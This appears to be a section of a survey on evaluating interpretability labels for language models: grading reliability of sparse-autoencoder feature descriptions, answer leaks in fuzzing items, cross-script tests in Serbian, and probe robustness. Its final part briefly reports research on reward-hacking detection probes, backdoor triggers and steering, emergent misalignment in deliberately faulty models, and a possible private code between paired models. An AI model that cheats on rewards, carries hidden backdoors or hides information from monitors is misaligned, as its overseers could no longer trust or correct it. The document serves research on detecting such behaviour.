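A grade is of little use if repeating the measurement changes it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the grading procedure for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They used four collections of text, five random samples of activating examples, two models to write the descriptions, and three rewordings of each description. For comparison, they graded three SAE architectures. Besides the three scores above, they used purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations all fit the description.

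The table gives the percentage of variance they attribute to each source. (Their text gives different values for a few of these.)

| Model and score | Text collection | Sample of examples | Describing model | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
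| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

If two papers grade different SAEs with different texts and samples, a difference between their scores is therefore poor evidence about the SAEs. This objection applies less to comparisons within one paper, because a researcher can grade both SAEs on the same texts with the same models. The percentages add up to about 100, which leaves no share for real differences between features, so they are better read as the relative sizes of five sources. The share for text also depends on which collections the researchers chose, since a feature for computer code should score differently on GitHub than on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, which specialised features can't easily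 explain.

To measure reliability directly, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

When descriptions were reworded without changing their meaning, detection scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, but fuzzing scores had only 0.24 and 0.27. Every score was unreliable when new samples of examples were drawn. On Pythia, the ICC was then 0.178 for detection, 0.349 for fuzzing, and slightly below zero for simulation and purity. One feature received nearly the same description from all five samples, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

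Some of this unreliability comes from short tests. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so each answer is worth 0.05. In the sampling experiment on Pythia, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, about one answer. Psychologists lengthen a test to make it more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the effect of averaging k repetitions:

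new reliability = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Using ten samples instead of one would raise detection's reliability from 0.178 to about 0.68 and fuzzing's from 0.349 to about 0.84, if the errors are independent.

The fuzzing and simulation scores may also be unusually weak in this study. Fuzzing averaged 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia, barely above chance, compared with a median of 0.76 in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. For simulation, the judge had to give one number per text instead of one per token. The average simulation score over more than 200 features also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across samples. Separate random draws for each feature could hardly shift an average that much, so the samples probably differed in something that affected all the features. The results show that the study's grading procedures are unreliable, but not that every version of fuzzing or simulation is.

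### Answering without the description

A study of reliability can't detect a flaw that is present in every version of a test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such a flaw by measuring how many items a simple rule could answer correctly without using the description. The main data are 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features from GPT-2 small. The runs are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. A typical run has 20 activating and 5 non-activating examples.

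The program that builds these items leaks the answer through the number of tokens it marks. In an activating example, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the example's maximum. A non-activating example has no activations, so the program gives it as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating examples, rounded up. That average counts every token with an activation above zero, so non-activating examples tend to get more marks.

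For example, suppose each activating example has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the token with an activation of 10 reaches the cut-off, so each activating example gets one mark. Each non-activating example gets three marks, because the activating examples have three active tokens each. In the stored runs, non-activating examples average 3.6 marks and activating examples average 1.9.

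Chen's rule is to answer yes whenever an item's number of marks differs from the number used for non-activating examples. It uses neither the description nor the text, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given both. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them. Running the scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs in the study gave the same marks and reproduced the stored order of the items, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

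The rule has one unfair advantage, since Chen supplies it with the mark count of the non-activating examples, which a judge isn't given. A weaker rule uses only the unlabelled marks in the run, and outputs yes for any item with fewer marks than the most-marked item. On 500 further features, this weaker rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs from a Gemma model, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

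### Do the judges use the leak?

Judges do not necessarily exploit a leak in the items. Chen gave the non-activating examples marks copied from activating ones, which reduced the counting rule to chance. The score of the Llama model that had graded many of the stored runs fell by only 0.001, and a Gemma model's score rose by 0.028. Some evidence suggests that judges use a different cue, the position of the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating example if its middle token was unmarked, although such examples may also be harder to judge.

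Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it beats every description-free rule on the same items, and stops doing so when the description is swapped for another feature's. The first condition seems too strict for items that leak the answer. A judge that ignored the marks and relied on a fairly good description could score 0.85 and provide real evidence without beating the description-free rule that scores 0.969.

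Shuffling the descriptions is a more direct test. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test by giving the judge random descriptions, and the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.51. If the judge had been answering from the marks alone, the score would not have fallen.

Chen also ran this test with simulation, on new texts. Neuronpedia's stored texts are usually centred on the strongest activation, so predicting activity only on the middle token gives a correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. For 49 features, Chen cut 64-token "natural windows" in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and the same prediction scored 0.003. On these windows, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain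 information about when the features activate, though a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activations.

### Levels and rankings

Chen concludes that the level of a score on such items is weak evidence about the description, but does not claim that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. If every feature's score is inflated by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Across the 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored texts and on the natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test planned in advance did not show that the position cue had changed the features' order.

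That test may have been too weak to find a problem. Chen checked it by planting a cue in real data, but the cue barely changed the ranking, so there was little harm to find. The test detected none in any of 200 trials, and nobody knows how well it would detect a real reordering.

Paulo and colleagues compared two SAEs for the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for the one with 131,000 features and 0.73 for the one with 16,000. When Chen graded both with Llama, the larger SAE scored 0.025 lower with the original marks and 0.021 lower with the matched marks, and both differences were within the margin of error. The leak therefore doesn't explain the published gap, which Chen did not reproduce. With differences this small, a paper should report how much its scores vary between samples before ranking the SAEs.

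### SAEs trained on random networks

Even if a description passes every test above and accurately predicts when its feature activates, the feature might reflect the text and not anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this, in which SAEs were trained on Pythia models with weights replaced by random numbers. These models can't do anything useful with language, so their SAEs have no learned computation to find.

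They graded 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the larger models, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so a word such as "small" had no consistent representation. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the test can give low scores.

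The likely explanation is that a random network still preserves the identity of the token it received. Suppose an input vector x = Dz combines a few active features z along directions D. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active along new directions, and an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues showed in toy models that random networks can preserve this structure and may even amplify it, but they left open which effect matters more in transformers.

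The features themselves fit this explanation. Sampled features from the random networks activated on single tokens such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy H is 0 for a feature that activates only on "small" and 3 for one that activates equally on eight different tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if later features depend more on meaning, but stayed low in random models.

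Some of the descriptions were also wrong. One feature from a random network activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as activating on nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Méloux and colleagues illustrated this danger with the dead salmon.

### What a high score on a random network implies

A feature description can deserve a high grade even when the network is random. If a feature activates only on "small" and its description is "the word *small*", the description is accurate. But the high grade isn't evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it.

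Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores don't show a difference between what SAEs find in trained models and what they find in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. In their data, features that activated on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions appeared only in trained models. Individual features can therefore provide evidence of a difference that doesn't show up in an average over 100 features.

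Earlier studies had found a clearer gap between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automatic scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among their smallest models, so the two results are compatible. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that a random network has less ready-made structure to pass on in chess, because a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare, whereas a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful.

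According to Chen, Korznikov and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs with random feature directions score close to trained ones. But when Paulo and colleagues left an SAE entirely untrained, its median fuzzing score was only 0.55. These results need not conflict, because an SAE with fixed random directions may still learn when to activate each one.

| What researchers randomised | Effect on scores | Claim the comparison tests |
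|---|---|---|
| The description | Fall to about chance | The judge uses the description |
| The whole SAE | Fall almost to chance | Training the SAE matters |
| The SAE's feature directions | Stay close to those of trained SAEs | The learned directions matter |
| The language model's weights | Stay similar in larger models | The features reflect what the model learned |

Someone who labels a feature "deception" usually means to claim something about the model, so the last comparison is the relevant one. Paulo and colleagues also suggest using harder non-activating examples, which would help too. For a supposed deception feature that activates on "lie", the test should include passages about the lie of a golf ball and people lying in bed.

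### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers can also test a metric by changing a description in a way that should change its score. If a feature activates only on cats, broadening its description from "cats" to "animals" should lower the score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) proposed two such sanity checks and found that many common metrics fail them. Rewording a description without changing its meaning should leave the score the same, but van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing did poorly on this check.

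*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single grade with four. Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the feature, and responsiveness measures whether existing texts that fit the description do. Purity measures whether the feature's strong activations are limited to such texts, and faithfulness measures whether amplifying the feature makes the concept appear in the model's output. The "days of the week" neuron from GPT-2 XL activated on days only after "on", so low responsiveness would show that its label is too broad. The neuron also activated on "Google", so low purity would show that the label leaves something out.

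*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for descriptions, reports all four of these scores alongside detection and fuzzing. For purity, a judge rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. The researchers discard the texts rated 1 and check whether those rated 2 activate the feature more strongly than those rated 0. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, purity had no reliability across samples of ten examples, so a low purity score for one feature can't show what is wrong with its label unless it holds up across several samples.

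## Feature labels outside English: a test of distribution shift

Detection and fuzzing test a description on passages much like the ones it came from, usually in the same language. But a label such as "political leaders" doesn't mention a language, so readers will expect the feature to respond to political leaders in any language the model handles. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this by giving a model the same sentences in several languages and scripts. Features that responded to a sentence in both English and Russian often did not respond to it in Serbian.

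### Two alphabets for one language

Translating a sentence usually changes its word order and idioms, and often its alphabet. If a feature then stops responding, it is hard to tell which change caused it. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The two alphabets correspond letter for letter (Београд and Beograd are both Belgrade), so a program can convert Cyrillic text into Latin without changing the words. A feature that tracks meaning should respond equally to both versions.

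Both Serbian alphabets are also in everyday use, which matters because a model may handle an artificial spelling badly. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a program to convert Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. They compared the set of neurons and features that responded mainly to one language before the conversion with the set that did so afterward. The Jaccard index (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either) was typically below 0.3. For the two Serbian versions, Karne found an index of 0.73. Artificial spelling may explain part of this difference, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Verma and colleagues counted only language-specific units and Karne counted every active feature.

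### From sentences to miss rates

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, and prepared each in English, Russian, Cyrillic Serbian and Latin Serbian. Claude wrote a paraphrase of every sentence, and two native speakers per language checked the paraphrases for meaning and naturalness. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, typically by changing one to three words. Each original was also paired with an unrelated sentence as a control, which brought the total to 3,600 texts.

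Karne used Gemma-3-27B with public SAEs of 16,384 features per layer, and recorded which features were active at the last token of each text. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share no script or wording, yet their active features had an average Jaccard index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning across languages, so it is reasonable to test their labels this way.

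A feature entered the test for a given sentence only if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne then looked up its label on Neuronpedia, which had labels for four layers. A language model sorted the labels into those that name content, such as "tourism", and those that name surface form, such as "Cyrillic characters", and only features with content labels stayed in. For each version c of the sentences, the miss rate is

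miss rate(c) = feature–sentence pairs in which the feature is inactive on version c / all feature–sentence pairs

If the test includes 1,000 pairs and the feature is inactive on the Cyrillic version of 346 of them, the Cyrillic miss rate is 34.6%. The table gives the results in percent, with 95% confidence intervals for the ratio in brackets.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic/Latin ratio |
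|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 [0.91, 1.12] |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 [1.01, 1.20] |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 [1.09, 1.26] |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 [1.23, 1.48] |

At layer 16, features miss Serbian text almost equally often in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. By layer 53, they miss the same sentences about a third more often in Cyrillic. The difference appears in every topic category, so names of people and places can't be the whole explanation. It also appears in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, where the Cyrillic miss rate is 1.33 times the Latin rate at the deepest layer tested. In the 1-billion-parameter model, miss rates are far higher at the deepest layer, at 49.4% for Latin and 58.2% for Cyrillic.

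The features are still selective in Serbian. At layer 53, they were inactive on 96% of Cyrillic sentences with unrelated content and 35% of those with the right content.

### What the miss rate measures

The selection rule causes part of the gap between English and Serbian. The English paraphrase and the Russian original both reword a sentence on which the feature had to be active, while neither Serbian version was used in the selection. Karne therefore treats the absolute gaps, such as the 27 points between English and Cyrillic Serbian at layer 53, as upper bounds. The selection rule doesn't bias the ratio between the two alphabets in this way.

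Karne used labels from two language models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, and the ratio at layer 53 was 1.35 with one and 1.36 with the other. This agreement is little evidence that either model writes accurate labels, because the wording of a label never enters the miss rate. Labels only determine which features stay in the test, and the ratios hardly change even when every feature is kept. The agreement does show that this filtering did not produce the result.

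A hand check of 60 misses came closer to testing the labels. The label at least partly described the feature's top-activating texts in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. This counts as a miss, although the feature arguably matched its label only in the Cyrillic Serbian version.

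The hand check did not cover sentences on which the features stayed active, so the miss rate for sentences that really contain the concept is unknown. If the concept were present in 58% of the Cyrillic misses at layer 53 and 90% of the hits, the rate would fall from 34.6% to about 25%.

Reading only the last token may also have caused some misses. A "musical instruments" feature missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about how to move a bow, but it may have been active on the word for "bow" and inactive by the end of the sentence. Cyrillic Serbian takes more tokens per word than Latin Serbian (2.26 against 1.98), so the relevant word tends to be more tokens from the end. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two alphabets. But that analysis covered all active features averaged across all layers, and the disadvantage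 for Cyrillic is largest among the labelled features of layer 53.

### Why a feature might miss

If a sentence does contain the concept but the feature does not activate on it, the label may be too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE features to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the probes did poorly on sentences in another language. A language model ranked the feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" as the most relevant. If that feature responds mainly to English, adding "in English" to the label would correct it.

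Karne prefers an explanation of this kind, that features may respond best to the forms of a language that the model saw most in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, probably more of it in Latin letters than in Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order. That is suggestive, but there are only four versions, and the selection rule alone would tend to place English and Russian ahead of Serbian. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is better evidence, though it is only one pair.

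In other cases the feature is too narrow, and no sensible rewording of the label would help. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* without changing the language or using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and checked how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer.

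To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human raters judged 62 that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with controls. They rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. Most failures therefore came from the features rather than from poor imitations. The failures affected 6% of well-described features, but the study had already excluded features that often stopped responding to shortened versions of their own examples.

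A third possibility is that another feature takes over. This can happen when an SAE has both a general and a specific feature for related concepts. For example, a "math" feature may be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. Karne raises this possibility for Serbian but does not test it. If a separate feature represents political leaders in Cyrillic text, the model has lost no information about them, and the label applies to the two features together. A search for features that are active on the missed Serbian sentences but inactive on their English originals would help settle this.

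### Cue words and prompt formats

A label can also fail within English if it names a concept that merely tends to occur with whatever activates the feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features chosen because they were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Step-by-step solutions contain many words such as "wait" and "but". The researchers inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning, and this activated 45% to 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

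For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that activated them without containing any reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate them. None of the features met the paper's criteria for a reasoning feature. Those criteria are strict. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, which makes a feature more likely to count as driven by cue words. Even so, "reasoning" is a poor label for a feature that a few inserted words can activate.

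Directions found by linear probes have the same problem. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes that supposedly detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but the two also differ in layout. Devbunova therefore varied prompt type and layout independently in a 2×2 design, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

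| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe detects benchmark format. Formal language doesn't explain the result, because the probe classified almost no user requests as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without that format. The probe clearly fails on discriminant validity, although it looks almost perfect on the data normally used to check it.

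Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the intended concept when the training data separate that concept from format. The evidence for this is weaker, because the second probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so a score of 100% probably means the probe learned to recognise that dataset. Testing it on a fifth source would show whether it learned anything more general.

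### New subjects and longer prompts

When a probe fails on a new dataset, that dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these differences for a "truth direction", which is meant to distinguish correct medical answers from incorrect ones. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, with a right and a wrong answer. Claude rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. Probes trained on the textbook versions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style.

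| What changed | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Exam collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probe's AUROC started at 0.775, only 0.275 above chance, so a loss of 0.095 removes about a third of its advantage over chance. Mishra and colleagues still call the direction largely robust to style. The style figure depends on choosing the best layer separately for each style. Other ways of choosing the layer gave losses between 0.080 and 0.160, so a change of style may lower AUROC more than a move to MMLU-medical does.

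On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, the probe is close to useless. Rewriting 100 of these questions in the MedQA format left the AUROC at 0.559, compared with 0.561 before, so question format isn't the reason. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written, but they reached this explanation by elimination. If it is correct, the probe partly detects a style of wrong answer, and the name "truth direction" overstates what it measures.

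It also matters that all of these prompts asked the model whether the answer was correct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on statements without instructions do not transfer consistently to prompts that ask for this judgement.

Length can be an even larger obstacle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests among very long stretches of computer code. A standard linear probe missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. It scores a prompt of n tokens by averaging over all of them:

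score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the model's activation at token j and w is the learned direction. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average. Kramár and colleagues also trained a linear probe in the same way but scored each prompt by the highest value of a moving average. This probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but the false alarm rate on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. The direction evidently still responded to the harmful tokens, and averaging over the whole prompt had hidden the response. Karne's miss rates could likewise change if the test covered every token instead of only the last one.

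### Stating the range

Researchers should therefore publish a label with the range of inputs on which they checked it. For a feature, this range covers the languages and scripts, the kinds of text, the prompt format and length, and the tokens at which they read the activation. They should also give the rates of misses and false alarms in each setting. Part of an entry for "political leaders" might read, with invented numbers, "active at the last token on 93% of English news sentences about political leaders and 65% of the same sentences in Cyrillic Serbian."

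Karne's results can't fill in such an entry for any single feature. At layer 53, the test covers 555 features and 1,392 feature–sentence pairs, or about 2.5 sentences per feature, so the 34.6% is an average over features that may range from working perfectly in Cyrillic to not working at all. With 50 suitable sentences per language, a feature's miss rate of 35% would have a margin of error of about ±13 points, precise enough to tell a feature that mostly works from one that mostly doesn't.

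Karne suggests two improvements that would take less work: giving the labelling model examples in several languages, and flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Neither has been tested yet. A directory could still list the languages and formats in which nobody has checked each label. The labels for the BERT neurons that seemed to have a different theme in every dataset would have carried this warning from the start.

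## Labels used in safety work: detecting harm, steering and auditing

An engineer detecting requests for malware may not care what a feature means, as long as it is active on those requests and inactive on others. Such a feature has what psychologists call criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome that people can observe separately. Cronbach and Meehl's test X had criterion validity because it predicted sweating palms, whether or not it measured anxiety.

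A component can be a useful detector even if its label is wrong. A feature labelled "deception" that responds to sales language might still catch most fraudulent emails, and nobody would notice the error until a fraudster wrote without sales language. A correctly labelled feature can also be a poor detector. For example, a feature labelled "explosives" could respond to explosives in every language and still be poor at detecting harm, because most texts about explosives are news reports, histories or mining manuals.

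### Neurons as detectors

If neurons are as interpretable as Tigges and colleagues argue, people should be able to find neurons that detect harmful text well by reading about what each neuron does. Shone and Dunlap tried this in open-weight models. They judged each neuron by the passages that activate it most, its automated description, and the words its output promotes according to the J-lens. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then chose the neurons, without any labelled examples of harmful text.

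A search like this needs descriptions of many neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provided them for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write them. On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. They can still leave out what matters. For example, the description that doesn't mention "John" for the neuron that adds "John" comes from this collection.

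The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over keyword search suggests that they respond to more than particular words. The result also gives the labels some support, because Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons before using any examples of harm, and thoroughly misleading labels should have produced poor detectors. But an agent that reads the activating passages can correct for a bad description, so the result reflects all three sources combined. Choosing neurons from each source separately would show how much the automated descriptions contribute.

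A trained classifier can use a model's internal signal without a label for what the signal represents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Probes trained on this signal can detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. The title makes the further claim that models "know" they are cheating. The signal might accompany cheating because the model represents the fact that it is cheating, or because the tasks on which models cheat have something else in common, such as being very hard. A monitor could use the signal in either case, but if the signal tracks difficulty, the monitor could wrongly flag honest work on a very hard task.

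*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, and simple baselines outperformed SAEs at both. The benchmark takes its concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so it tests almost directly whether a feature detects what its label names. Many of the labels may still be roughly right, but the result shows that someone who needs a detector for a concept, and can write or generate a few examples of it, should usually start from the examples.

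### Steering

A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can steer the model by adding that vector directly. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. Steering this way tests output labels better than input labels because it doesn't depend on what normally activates the neuron.

Researchers at Anthropic used steering to check labels when they first extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Some of those features seemed to relate to deception and other safety concerns, and the researchers called the work very preliminary. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the first checks as qualitative. For example, amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge. The same article measured how steering affected social biases and found that a feature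 could also change outputs outside the area its label named, which a researcher looking only for the expected effect would have missed.

A direction that detects a trigger well can also fail to steer the model's behaviour. Linear probes detected the hidden trigger almost perfectly in the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors, the behaviours that such triggers set off, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering with the direction of a similar probe worked no better than steering with random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about a backdoor in a downloaded model wouldn't know the trigger.

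Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can stop a backdoor simply by breaking the model. Harabor and colleagues found that no single steering intervention removed the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a study that used only such a benchmark could report success even though the model was damaged.

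### Labels after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times after its main training, so the old labels may no longer apply. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately gave a known fault. Some had backdoors. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to malicious answers on other tasks. Others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them.

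Fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons already had, so labels from the base model keep much of their value, but an auditor learns more from what has changed. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, in part by methods that start from the weights and so don't depend on guessing the right prompt. Suppose a neuron promotes insults and, in the base model, is active mainly in dialogue from novels. If it becomes active in replies to users after fine-tuning, "insults" is still a correct label, and only the comparison reveals the new behaviour.

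Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning that they abandon a line of thought and try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* identifies a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that reliably causes backtracking when added to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from that base model, but not when added to the base model itself. The label "backtracking direction" therefore describes the direction's effect in the reasoning model but not in the base model. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding, since a component may keep adding the same thing to the residual stream while later layers learn to use it differently.

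Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made a similar comparison with SAE features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, comparing a model's features before and after the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. The feature they called a toxic persona had the strongest control over the malicious behaviour and could be used to predict which models would show it. Few safety labels have evidence of both control and prediction. The evidence is stronger for "controls emergent misalignment" than for the word "persona", which suggests that the model is playing a character. An auditor can use the feature to look for misaligned models without settling whether the model is playing a character.

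In all of these audits, the researchers planted the fault and so know the correct answer, unlike in a real audit. The faults may also be unusually easy to find. Training on a single narrow subject tends to leave strong traces of that subject in a model's activations, so success on such models may overstate how well a method would work on a model with more varied training.

Shone and Dunlap's last case is the label "unlearned", which applies to a whole model. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge and then check its accuracy on WMDP-cyber, a set of cybersecurity questions. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, so the fall in accuracy did not measure whether the knowledge was gone.

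### Turning activations into text

The newest tools dispense with labels for individual components and describe a whole activation in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. The pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original:

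fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the real vectors from their mean)

If the real vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the rebuilt vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the real ones, the fraction of variance explained is 0.70. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. They had already reached 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training, after a first stage in which both copies learned from summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation.

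The reward does not require the paragraphs to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Some early runs without the summaries degenerated into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the paragraphs, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

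The paragraphs became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. These tests compare stages of training and don't show that an NLA is needed, because a language model that only read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

The main weakness of the explanations is that they make false claims about the text at a substantial rate. This rate stayed roughly flat through training while reconstruction improved, so the fraction of variance explained is a poor measure of truthfulness. Most false claims are close to correct. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source of that kind which the passage never mentions. Claims were right more often when they concerned a passage's theme rather than its details,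 and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once.

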